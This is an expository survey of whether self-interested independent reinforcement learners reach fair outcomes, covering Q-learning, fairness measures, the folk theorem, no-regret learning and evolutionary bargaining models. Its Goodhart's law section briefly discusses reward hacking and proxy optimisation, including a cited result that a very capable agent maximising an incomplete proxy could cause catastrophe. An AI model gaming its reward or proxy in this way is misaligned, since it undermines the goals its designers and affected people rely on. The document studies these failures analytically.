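# Do self-interested learning agents reach fair outcomes? Independent reinforcement learning with and without fairness objectives

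## Independent learners and the meanings of a fair outcome

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several programs learning by trial and error in a shared environment. In many of these systems, including pricing software for shops and bidding software for advertisers, each program learns only to raise its own score. Its objective doesn't include fairness to the other programs or to anyone else. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied whether such programs share gains fairly anyway and whether adding a fairness objective helps, though they have often meant different things by "fair".

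### Agents and games

*Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) uses "agent" to mean an entity in some environment that can act flexibly and on its own to meet its objectives. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximize its reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An independent learner changes its policy based on its own experience and reward, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A designer can add an explicit fairness objective, which is a term in an agent's reward or a goal for the whole group that scores how evenly payoffs are distributed.

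A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation many times and can react to what happened before. In a Markov game, the players' actions can change the situation they face next. Fishing is an example, since today's catch affects how many fish are left tomorrow.

The game theory concepts of Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality recur throughout the subject, but neither has much to do with fairness. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical game with two equilibria, one with payoffs of 15 and 10 and the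 other with payoffs of 1 and 11. Both are Pareto-optimal because the second player gets 1 more in the second equilibrium, even though the first player gets 14 less.

Games also differ in what makes them hard. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if all cooperate. A bargaining problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently, so they all want a deal but disagree about which one.

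### How an independent learner learns

The simplest widely used method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry is its running estimate of the long-term reward from taking that action there. After every step it corrects one entry, by a rule that Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in this form (leaving aside a switch for the end of a game):

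Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the agent's new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for any action a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count; a value of 0.9 is equivalent to giving each round a one-in-ten chance of being the last. The square bracket holds the error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate η is the fraction of that error by which the entry changes.

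Suppose η is 0.1, γ is 0.9, there is a single state and the table starts at zero. An action that yields a reward of 3 raises its entry to 0.3. If it yields 3 again, the error is 3 + 0.27 − 0.3 = 2.97 and the entry rises to 0.597. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it picks at random so that it keeps learning about the others. In a repeated game, the state can be a memory of the last round, which lets the agent learn to respond to what its partner did. For problems too large for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead, which makes the method a form of deep reinforcement learning.

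Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, directly adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions. They make an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual, and less likely if it led to less.

The Q-learning rule does not include the other player's payoff, and that player affects the update only through r and s′. Because the other player is usually learning too, the environment changes while the agent is still estimating it, so an estimate that was once correct may no longer hold.

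### Three results in one game

In Bach or Stravinsky, a small bargaining problem, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the symmetric version that Stastny and colleagues use, the payoffs are 3 and 2 if both go to Bach, 2 and 3 if both go to Stravinsky, and 0 each if they go to different concerts. When the game is repeated, play can settle into very different patterns.

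The players may both always go to Bach. They always coordinate, and neither gains by going elsewhere alone, so this is an equilibrium, but one player gets 3 every time and the other gets 2. They may instead take strict turns between the two concerts, which gives each an average of 2.5. Or each may always go to its own favourite concert alone, which gives both an equal payoff of 0.

Two learners that care only about their own reward have good reason to avoid the clashes. They have a much less clear reason to take turns rather than let one of them always win, since both patterns produce a total of 5 per round and the favoured player would lose by switching. Agents with a common goal can also coordinate well without sharing evenly. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of pursuers to catch an evader. The teams needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated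 coordination, but the strategies they learned were unfair, with most of the captures going to one member.

An outcome can also be equal but inefficient. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which de Jong and colleagues describe, two travellers separately report the value of lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two figures, with a $2 bonus for whoever gave it and a $2 penalty for the other. Each therefore wants to report just under the other, and perfectly rational players undercut each other until both report $2, which leaves them with an equal but very poor outcome. People typically report something near the maximum, such as $98 out of $100, and receive $90 or more.

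### What "fair" can refer to

Fairness can refer to how the agents divide the payoffs or to how evenly they share access over time. Suppose the concertgoers spend fifty nights at Bach and then fifty at Stravinsky. Their totals over the hundred nights match those of strict alternation, but one player sees only the other's favourite for the first fifty. How much this matters depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and the pattern repeating forever, alternation gives a weighted average of 2.53 per round to the player whose favourite comes first and 2.47 to the other. Blocks of fifty give 2.99 and 2.01, nearly the same as always going to Bach. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the players could instead follow a fair coin that both can see, which equalises the payoffs in expectation. The coin does not guarantee even access in the short run, since there is a one in eight chance that the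 same player gets its favourite on each of the first four nights.

An outcome that is fair to the agents may seem unfair to people outside the game. For example, two sellers who keep their prices high and split the customers evenly treat each other fairly, but their customers are not players, and the customers' losses don't count in either seller's payoff. A study that measures only the division between agents can report this outcome as fair, so it helps to check whose interests a study counted.

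Researchers mostly use one of a few measures of how evenly payoffs are divided. The Gini index adds up the payoff gaps over all ordered pairs of agents and divides by 2n²m, where n is the number of agents and m their average payoff. It is 0 when everyone gets the same. Its maximum is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two agents, so values from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. A cruder measure is the ratio of the lowest payoff to the highest, which is 1 under perfect equality and 0 when someone gets nothing.

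Welfare functions combine all players' payoffs into one score that also reflects how much there is to share. For two players with long-run payoffs V₁ and V₂, the utilitarian function is the sum, V₁ + V₂, the egalitarian function is the lower payoff, and the Nash function is the product. In Bach or Stravinsky, the measures have the following values.

| Result | Average payoffs | Gini index | Lowest ÷ highest | Sum | Lowest | Product |
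|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 3 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Strict turns | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Constant clashes | 0 and 0 | 0 by convention | 1 by convention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turn-taking and constant clashes both get a perfect score on the Gini index and the ratio. The sum of payoffs is the same whether the players take turns or one of them always wins. Only the lowest payoff and the product of payoffs rank turn-taking strictly first and clashes last, which is a reason to report more than one measure.

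Two of the three welfare functions, the sum and the lowest payoff, can favour different outcomes when one player's payoffs are measured in different units. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, as in a switch from dollars to dimes, Bach pays 3 and 20 and Stravinsky pays 2 and 30. The sum then favours Stravinsky every night, the lowest payoff favours Bach every night, and the product, which is the Nash function, still favours an even mix of the two. Stastny and colleagues list this immunity to rescaling among the properties that the Nash function has and the other two lack. Anyone who adds up or compares the rewards of separately designed agents assumes that one point means the same to each, and often nothing supports that assumption.

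In their full form, the Nash and egalitarian functions also subtract what each player would get without a deal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10. If both would get 0 from disagreement, both functions give a split of 5 and 5. If the first agent has an outside option worth 6, both give 8 and 2. The functions therefore account for bargaining power, and whether 8 and 2 is fair depends on one's view of the outside option.

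### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in the context of monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) more exactly defines a Goodhart effect as one that occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that the optimiser uses for it.

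They distinguish four ways in which this can happen. In the regressional kind, picking the highest scores also favours lucky errors. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The causal kind comes from interfering with the measure itself, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. In the adversarial kind, a second party exploits the measure for its own aims.

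The damage depends partly on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error term. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal, and optimising harder does harm. The strength of the optimiser matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy can improve on the status quo when a sufficiently limited agent pursues it, even where a very capable agent maximising a similarly incomplete proxy would cause a catastrophe. The theorem is about a single agent, but it is a reason for care in interpreting experiments with simple learners, because a reward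 that works well enough for them may not work for stronger ones.

The law applies both to agents' own rewards and to fairness scores. Designers often give each agent a selfish objective because, in ordinary conditions, agents that do well for themselves make the system do well, so an agent's own reward serves as a proxy for a good collective result. A Gini index or payoff ratio likewise serves as a proxy for fairness once it becomes something to optimise, and the table above shows that it can be perfect when every agent gets nothing. Experiments with turn-taking agents have found subtler failures of such scores, and including an aversion to inequality in an agent's reward raises the same concern.

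A system with several optimisers can fail in more ways than a system with one. Manheim (2018) sorts these additional failures into five types in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

Accidental steering happens when agents jointly push a system somewhere that none of them would have pushed it alone. Fishing fleets in separate regions can each take a catch that looks harmless locally, until the combined catch crosses a threshold and the whole fish population collapses. Manheim's other example is a pair of simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

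Coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then need money to use what they won. Suppose two agents each have 10 units of money. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left, whereas if both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Constant clashing in Bach or Stravinsky is also a coordination failure.

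The remaining types require an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, one agent uses its model of another to steer it into mistakes, as when a trader buys to trigger other traders' programs. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding a victim false evidence or hiding true evidence from it. Fake product reviews are an everyday example. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the machinery the victim runs on and can rewrite the victim's reward.

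All five are of limited use here because Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as behaviour that harms the agent's own outcome as a result of what others do. The player who always gets Bach is not harmed in this way, and neither are two sellers who overcharge their customers. Manheim also excludes systems that never try to optimise for social preferences such as fairness, calling these "more basic failures of system design".

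Not every unfair result of selfish learning is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. The proxy has been "hacked" if optimising it leaves the true goal worse off than the base policy did. In one of the paper's cases, a traffic simulator, average speed stands in for short commutes. The two correlate under normal driving but stop correlating under heavy optimisation. A reward that was the exact opposite of the goal from the beginning would also lead to bad results, but it would never have been a proxy under this definition.

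Their test is for one optimiser, but it extends fairly easily to Bach or Stravinsky. If both players at first choose concerts by tossing separate coins, a player's own payoff is an excellent proxy for the joint total. The two correlate at 0.96, since both are high when the players meet and zero when they do not. If each player then holds out for its favourite and waits for the other to give in, the joint total falls from an average of 2.5 per round to 0, and the Goodhart label fits. The label does not fit evenness in the single round, because own payoff was never a proxy for it. The only even rounds are the clashes, so under the same coin-tossing a player's own payoff correlates with evenness at −0.96.

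Unequal power, like optimisation, can separate self-interested bargaining from even splits. When agents have equal outside options, those that bargain hard for themselves may still split evenly for a long time, and a designer may come to rely on this. If one agent then gets an outside option worth 6 out of 10, hard bargaining no longer leads to an even split, even though no agent's reward function has changed.

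The label "reward hacking" does not fit an agent that divides 10 points with a partner who has no say. If the agent picks splits at random, its own share has zero correlation with how even the split is. When it learns to keep all 10, it is maximizing the reward it was given. Laidlaw and colleagues show that keeping an agent close to its base policy can prevent the hacking of a proxy that used to work. For the agent that keeps everything, this would at best preserve the fairness of random splits. Someone who wants an even split will have to add it to the objective or change the rules of the game.

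## What game theory predicts for self-interested learners

A self-interested learner that divides 10 points with a powerless partner has no reason to share. It may have one if the game is repeated and the partner can respond, because a partner who does badly in one round can refuse to cooperate in the next. Such threats can sustain a fair arrangement even among entirely selfish players, but they can also sustain a very unfair one, and equilibrium theory alone gives no reason to expect the fair outcome over the unfair one.

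### The folk theorem

The main result is the folk theorem, which relies on each player's minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when it responds as well as it can. For any average payoffs that the players could jointly achieve and that give each of them more than its minimax value, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs if the players are patient enough (γ close enough to 1) (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*).

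In the proof, the players follow a pattern of actions that produces the chosen payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax value from then on. The departing player gains for one round but loses in every later round, and for a patient player the total loss is larger than the gain.

A threat may not be credible if carrying it out also hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin show that with two players, the theorem still holds when players must want to carry out every threat. After a departure, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. For three or more players, they add the condition that payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can later reward those who punished. Without this condition, the result can fail. In one of their examples,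 three players always receive the same payoff as each other and have a minimax value of 0, but no equilibrium with credible threats gives them an average below 1/4.

The players also need enough information about each other's actions. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extend the theorem to players who see only noisy public results of those actions. Their main condition is that, under some patterns of play, players can use the results to tell one player's departure from another's, so that they know whom to punish.

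Finally, the game can't have a last round that everyone knows about. If it does, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect throughout, because players will defect in the last round and so have no reason to cooperate in any earlier one. Cooperation becomes possible again if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy" in a suitable way. But Fudenberg and Maskin show for two players that varying the type of craziness can again support nearly any payoffs above the minimax values.

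### An unequal equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose in each round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player scores higher in a round by defecting, whatever the other player does. A player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, which is the minimax value.

The players can also alternate between a round of mutual cooperation and a round in which only player 1 defects. Player 1 then averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. This penalty is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of a single round.

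The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player ever gains by departing from it. Player 1 cannot gain by departing in the round when it defects alone, because it already receives 5, the highest payoff in the game. The table gives the discounted totals for the other three cases.

| Who might depart, and when | Total from going along | Total from departing | Smallest γ that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
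| Player 2, in the cooperative round | 3/(1 − γ²) | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | 0.84 |
| Player 2, in the round when only player 1 defects | 3γ/(1 − γ²) | 1/(1 − γ) | 0.50 |
| Player 1, in the cooperative round | (3 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²) | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | 0.37 |

Player 2 is hardest to keep in line in the cooperative round, when it could take 5 instead of 3 and also avoid the next round's 0. Going along is worthwhile if 3/(1 − γ²) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ² gives 3 ≥ 5 + γ − 4γ², or

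4γ² − γ − 2 ≥ 0,

which holds when γ is at least (1 + √33)/8, about 0.84. If γ is 0.9, player 2 expects a total of 15.8 from going along and 14 from defecting. If γ is 0.8, the totals are 8.3 and 9, and the arrangement fails.

Player 2 accepts the arrangement because 1.5 is better than 1. The outcome is also Pareto-optimal, because any change that raised player 2's average would lower player 1's. Player 1 could get even more by defecting alone in just under two-thirds of rounds. It would then average almost 4.33 and leave player 2 with barely more than 1, and the folk theorem covers this case too.

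With the same penalty, mutual cooperation in every round requires a γ of only 0.5, so it is easier to sustain than this particular unequal pattern. But impatience does not reliably protect the weaker player. If the two players take turns being the lone defector, the arrangement can last with γ as low as 0.25, and both average 2.5 over a long stretch. At γ = 0.25, however, the player who defects first has a weighted average of 4 and the other has 1.

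The arrangements available to learners also depend partly on what their designers let them remember. After a round in which only player 1 defected, player 2 should cooperate if the defection was scheduled and retaliate if it wasn't. A learner that remembers only the last round can't tell which it was.

Stastny and colleagues describe repeated-game equilibria as norms, each consisting of a pattern of normal behaviour, a rule for recognising departures from it, and a punishment for those departures. "Always cooperate" and "player 1 may defect every second round" are both norms in this sense. Self-interest explains why players keep to whichever norm is already in place, but not why they have that norm rather than another.

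### Gradient learning in Bach or Stravinsky

The folk theorem concerns arrangements that can last once players have settled into them, but which ones learners reach depends on how they learn. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) studies all games with two players and two actions, where each player keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that most increases its own expected payoff. Each strategy is a single probability, so a player can't react to earlier rounds or take turns.

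In Bach or Stravinsky, let p be the probability that the row player, who prefers Bach, goes to Bach. Let q be the probability that the column player, who prefers Stravinsky, goes to Bach. Their expected payoffs are

row: 3pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

column: 2pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q)

The row player's payoff changes with p at a rate of 5q − 2, and the column player's payoff changes with q at a rate of 5p − 3. The row player therefore moves towards Bach when the column player chooses it more than 40% of the time, and the column player moves towards Bach when the row player chooses it more than 60% of the time.

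Adding the slopes gives the rate of change of p + q, which is 5(p + q) − 5. The quantity z = p + q − 1 therefore changes at the rate 5z. It grows exponentially, as z(0)e^(5t), until p or q reaches 0 or 1. Both players end up always going to Bach if z starts positive, and always going to Stravinsky if it starts negative.

Suppose the row player starts at p = 0.5 and the column player at q = 0.51, so z = 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.01, z grows by 5% per step, and after about 100 steps both players always go to Bach. If the column player had started at 0.49 instead, both would have ended up at Stravinsky, and their permanent payoffs of 3 and 2 would have been swapped.

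If z is exactly zero, the probabilities move to p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the game's mixed equilibrium. The players then miss each other 52% of the time and average 1.2 each. This is the only equal outcome the process can reach, but both players would do better at a shared concert, where even the disfavoured one gets 2. It is also unstable, since any disturbance that makes z nonzero starts the exponential growth again.

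This instability also arises in larger games. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that under follow-the-regularized-leader, a broad family of learning rules, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if every player has a single best response there. The mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky fails this condition because each player is indifferent between the two concerts.

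Gradient learners in the prisoner's dilemma do reach an equal outcome. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, so both players' probabilities of cooperating fall to zero and they get 1 each. Singh and colleagues proved that in every two-player, two-action game, the learners' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies cycle forever. In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is equal but gives both players a low payoff, while in the other game it is efficient but unequal.

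### What no-regret learning guarantees

Gradient learning is one of many learning processes, and some guarantees cover a whole class of them. A player's regret is what the best single action would have earned if played in every round, minus what the player actually earned, with the other players' moves held fixed. A no-regret algorithm drives average regret per round to zero or below, whatever the other players do.

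If all the players use such algorithms, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines these with an imaginary mediator, who draws a combination of actions from some distribution and privately recommends to each player its action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player weakly prefers following the recommendations to committing in advance to one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because each player must also have no reason to deviate after hearing its recommendation. Algorithms that satisfy a correspondingly stricter regret condition lead to correlated equilibria.

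The set of coarse correlated equilibria is large in Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose both players choose Bach in a fraction w of rounds and Stravinsky in the rest. The row player averages 2 + w. It would average 3w by always choosing Bach and 2(1 − w) by always choosing Stravinsky, and neither is ever higher than 2 + w. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so every w from 0 to 1 gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. The row and column players' average payoffs can therefore range from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3, including 2.5 each. The set also contains the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 1.2.

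The guarantee does rule out constant clashes. If the column player always goes to Stravinsky, the row player would have got 2 per round by going there too. More generally, whatever the column player does, one of the two fixed actions would have given the row player at least 1.2 per round, and the same is true for the column player. No-regret learning therefore guarantees each player a long-run average of at least 1.2 per round, but it does not determine how the players divide anything above that.

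The guarantee is much more specific in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Against the same moves by the other player, always defecting would have earned more than any sequence that includes cooperation. Two players who cooperate in every round get 3 each, but each has a regret of 2 per round because defecting would have earned 5. In the unequal arrangement above, player 2 averages 1.5 but would have averaged 3 by always defecting. No-regret learning rules out both arrangements because regret holds the other player's moves fixed, and so ignores the retaliation that the folk theorem's equilibria depend on.

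In larger games, the guarantee can be even weaker. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

### The limits of learning from one's own payoffs

Independent learners don't know each other's rewards, which limits the outcomes they are guaranteed to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if the way each player adjusts its strategy can depend on the other players' behaviour but not on their payoff functions. They prove that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled process converges to a Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with a single equilibrium.

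One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose each action with probability one half. Suppose player 1's probabilities drift slightly away from one half while the others' stay there. Slightly changing only player 3's payoffs gives a nearby game in which this new position is the equilibrium. A process that converges in every game has to keep player 1 still at that position in the nearby game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled process must also keep it still in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects its own drift, and the equilibrium can't attract play from every nearby position.

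The theorem is about reaching equilibrium, but uncoupledness also prevents a learner from aiming for an equal division, though it might still reach one. An uncoupled learner has no information about whether it is ahead or behind. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, an uncoupled row player would respond to the same moves in the same way even if the column player's rewards were ten times as large.

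Later work has narrowed the limit on convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, find that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, whenever one exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simpler process reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

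For equilibria in general, the question remains open. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning process, coupled or uncoupled, converges to the Nash equilibria in a strong sense. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the proof uses a game with special numerical coincidences in its payoffs and a very demanding definition of convergence. Under weaker definitions, players can converge by picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But even one step requires a computation as hard as finding the equilibrium, which most computer scientists believe is intractable. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every process that always converges has this problem, and note that nobody has found a counterexample in seven decades.

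### Where learning provably converges, and who gets what

Independent learning has been proved to converge to an exact or approximate equilibrium in some classes of games. *Independent learning in stochastic games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) reviews these results, beginning with fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past actions. The players' estimates of each other converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in identical-interest games, where all players receive the same payoff. In two-player games of both classes, a form of Q-learning in which players don't see each other's actions converges to an approximate equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues extend this result to zero-sum Markov games. Other researchers have proved convergence for Markov games in which some sequence of improvements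 by single players always leads to an equilibrium, but their method requires players to keep their strategies fixed during shared exploration periods.

Most of these proofs assume that agents store their learned values in a table. When agents use neural networks and update simultaneously, common independent methods have no general guarantee of convergence, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

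The two best-understood classes of games raise little question of fairness. In an identical-interest game, the payoffs are equal by definition. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so it is determined by the rules of the game. With more players, payoffs can differ between equilibria even in a zero-sum game. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) describes a competitive network game in which Q-learners that don't explore can converge to any of several equilibria, with arbitrary differences between two of the agents' payoffs.

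Potential games are a more useful class here. In these games, a single function of the players' joint action, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches action. Several learning processes, including Q-learning and fictitious play, converge to equilibria in potential games. Bach or Stravinsky is a potential game whose potential is 3 when both players choose the same concert, 1 when each chooses its own favourite, and 0 when each chooses the other's favourite. The convergence proofs therefore apply, but they don't determine which player gets its favourite.

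Some researchers design learning rules that select among equilibria. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends several of these rules from one-shot games to Markov games. One is log-linear learning, in which a randomly chosen player updates its action and usually picks the better one, but makes mistakes at a small rate ε. As ε falls to zero, play concentrates on the outcomes with the highest potential. In Bach or Stravinsky, the two coordinated outcomes tie for the highest potential, so in the very long run the players spend equal time at each concert. With ε at 0.01, however, they switch only about once in 40,000 rounds, so after discounting the result is hardly different from always going to the same concert.

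Another rule gives each agent a "mood". A content agent nearly always repeats its last action. A discontented agent picks at random and becomes content again with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its payoff, between 0 and 1. If two agents are discontented, the chance that both become content is ε^(2 − r₁ − r₂), which depends only on the sum of their payoffs. This is roughly why the rule selects the outcome with the highest total, provided the agents' payoffs are sufficiently interdependent, even though each agent knows only its own payoff. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome "Pareto-optimal", by which they mean that it has the largest sum of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky that pays 4 and 1 at Bach and 2 each at Stravinsky. The mood rule would favour Bach because its total is 5 rather than 4, even though one player gets four times as much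 as the other.

Exploration also selects among equilibria, though people rarely design it for that purpose. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) shows that a smoothed form of Q-learning can reach a unique equilibrium in any game if the agents explore enough. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players who explore equally get the same payoff at this equilibrium because the game is symmetric. But that payoff is at most 1.25, because they explore so much that they choose different events at least half the time.

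A smaller amount of exploration can still lead learners to a worse equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives an example with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3. Independent learners that never stop exploring choose the one worth 3 because it is more robust to a partner's mistakes. More data or a larger network would not change this. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the two concerts are equally robust, so robustness favours neither player, and the outcome depends on starting points and chance. Predictions about shares therefore have to come from studying particular populations and learners, using evolutionary models and simulations of Q-learning. Some of the evolutionary models favour equal splits.

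## Evolutionary models of dividing a resource

Models of populations that adapt over many encounters provide the best theoretical case that fairness can arise without anyone aiming for it. The agents in these models care only about their own payoffs, yet they often end up dividing resources equally. This result depends heavily on the agents being interchangeable and weakens once they can tell each other apart.

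### The Nash demand game

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a resource without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the resource, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get a lower payoff, usually 0. Any two demands that exactly use up the resource form a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would push the total above what is available, and one who asked for less would get less. An even split and a 90–10 split are therefore both equilibria.

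In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) reviews evolutionary models of a small version of the game in which players demand 3, 5 or 7 from a resource of 10. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own demand | Other demands 3 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Agents meet random partners from a large population, and their behaviour changes with experience. In some models, agents copy whatever is working well for others. In the standard version, called the replicator dynamics, the fraction of agents making a given demand grows in proportion to how far that demand's payoff exceeds the population average. In other models, each agent remembers its recent opponents' demands, expects the next opponent to behave similarly, and picks the demand with the highest expected payoff.

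### Why copying favours the equal split

Suppose a third of the population makes each demand. A demand of 3 always earns 3. A demand of 5 succeeds against two-thirds of partners and earns 3.33 on average, while a demand of 7 succeeds against only a third and earns 2.33. Agents copy those who demand 5 until everyone demands 5.

According to O'Connor, populations tend to reach this outcome because it is efficient. It is the only state in which any two agents who meet use up the whole resource. If everyone demands 3, each pair leaves 4 units unclaimed, and if everyone demands 7, nobody gets anything.

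The population can also settle into a mixture of passive agents, who demand 3, and aggressive agents, who demand 7. If x is the fraction of passive agents, demanding 7 earns 7x on average, while demanding 3 always earns 3. The two demands do equally well when x = 3/7. If more agents switch to 7, x falls and demanding 7 earns less than 3 on average, so the population moves back towards the mixture. A newcomer demanding 5 succeeds only against the passive agents and earns an average of 5 × 3/7, about 2.1, so other agents don't copy it.

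Everyone averages 3 in this state, compared with 5 under the equal split. Two aggressive agents meet in about 33% of encounters and get nothing, while two passive agents meet in about 18% and leave part of the resource unclaimed. The long-run averages are equal, but the population wastes 40% of the available resource.

The state a population reaches depends on its starting proportions. If 45% demand 3, 10% demand 5 and 45% demand 7, a demand of 5 earns only 2.75, less than either alternative, so it dies out. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, populations with randomly chosen starting proportions reach fair division about 62% of the time under the replicator dynamics.

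The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose 1996 work started much of this literature, found that the equal split does much better if agents tend to meet others who behave as they do. Suppose an agent meets someone with its own strategy with probability c, and a random member of the population otherwise. In the passive-aggressive mixture, a newcomer demanding 5 now earns 15/7 + 5c, which exceeds 3 when c is above 6/35, or about 17%. The demand of 5 can then spread even if very few agents make it at first.

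Such correlation could arise when agents deal mainly with their neighbours and copy them, and spatial models do reach fair division more reliably. But selfish agents would not always want it, because an aggressive agent does best by finding passive partners and avoiding other aggressive ones. If agents can choose whom to deal with, the correlation may therefore be negative, with aggressive agents mostly meeting passive ones.

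### Best replies and random errors

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young studied agents from two populations who respond to a sample of past bargains and occasionally make random demands. These random errors eventually move the population out of any convention. If they are rare enough, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes the most errors to leave.

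The game with three demands shows why this favours equality. Suppose both sides expect demands of 5. An agent will lower its demand to 3 once more than 40% of the demands it remembers are 7, because a demand of 5 then earns less than 3. Now suppose one side demands 7 and the other 3. An agent on the favoured side will lower its demand to 5 once more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the demands it remembers are 5. All other ways out of either convention need a larger fraction of unexpected demands, so the equal convention is harder to upset.

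In Young's model, the two sides split the resource equally in the long run if they are alike, including in how much of the past they can see. If one side sees twice as many past bargains as the other, and each side's payoff equals its share, the better-informed side gets close to two-thirds in the long run. A few stray demands make up a smaller part of a larger sample, so they are less likely to make that side concede.

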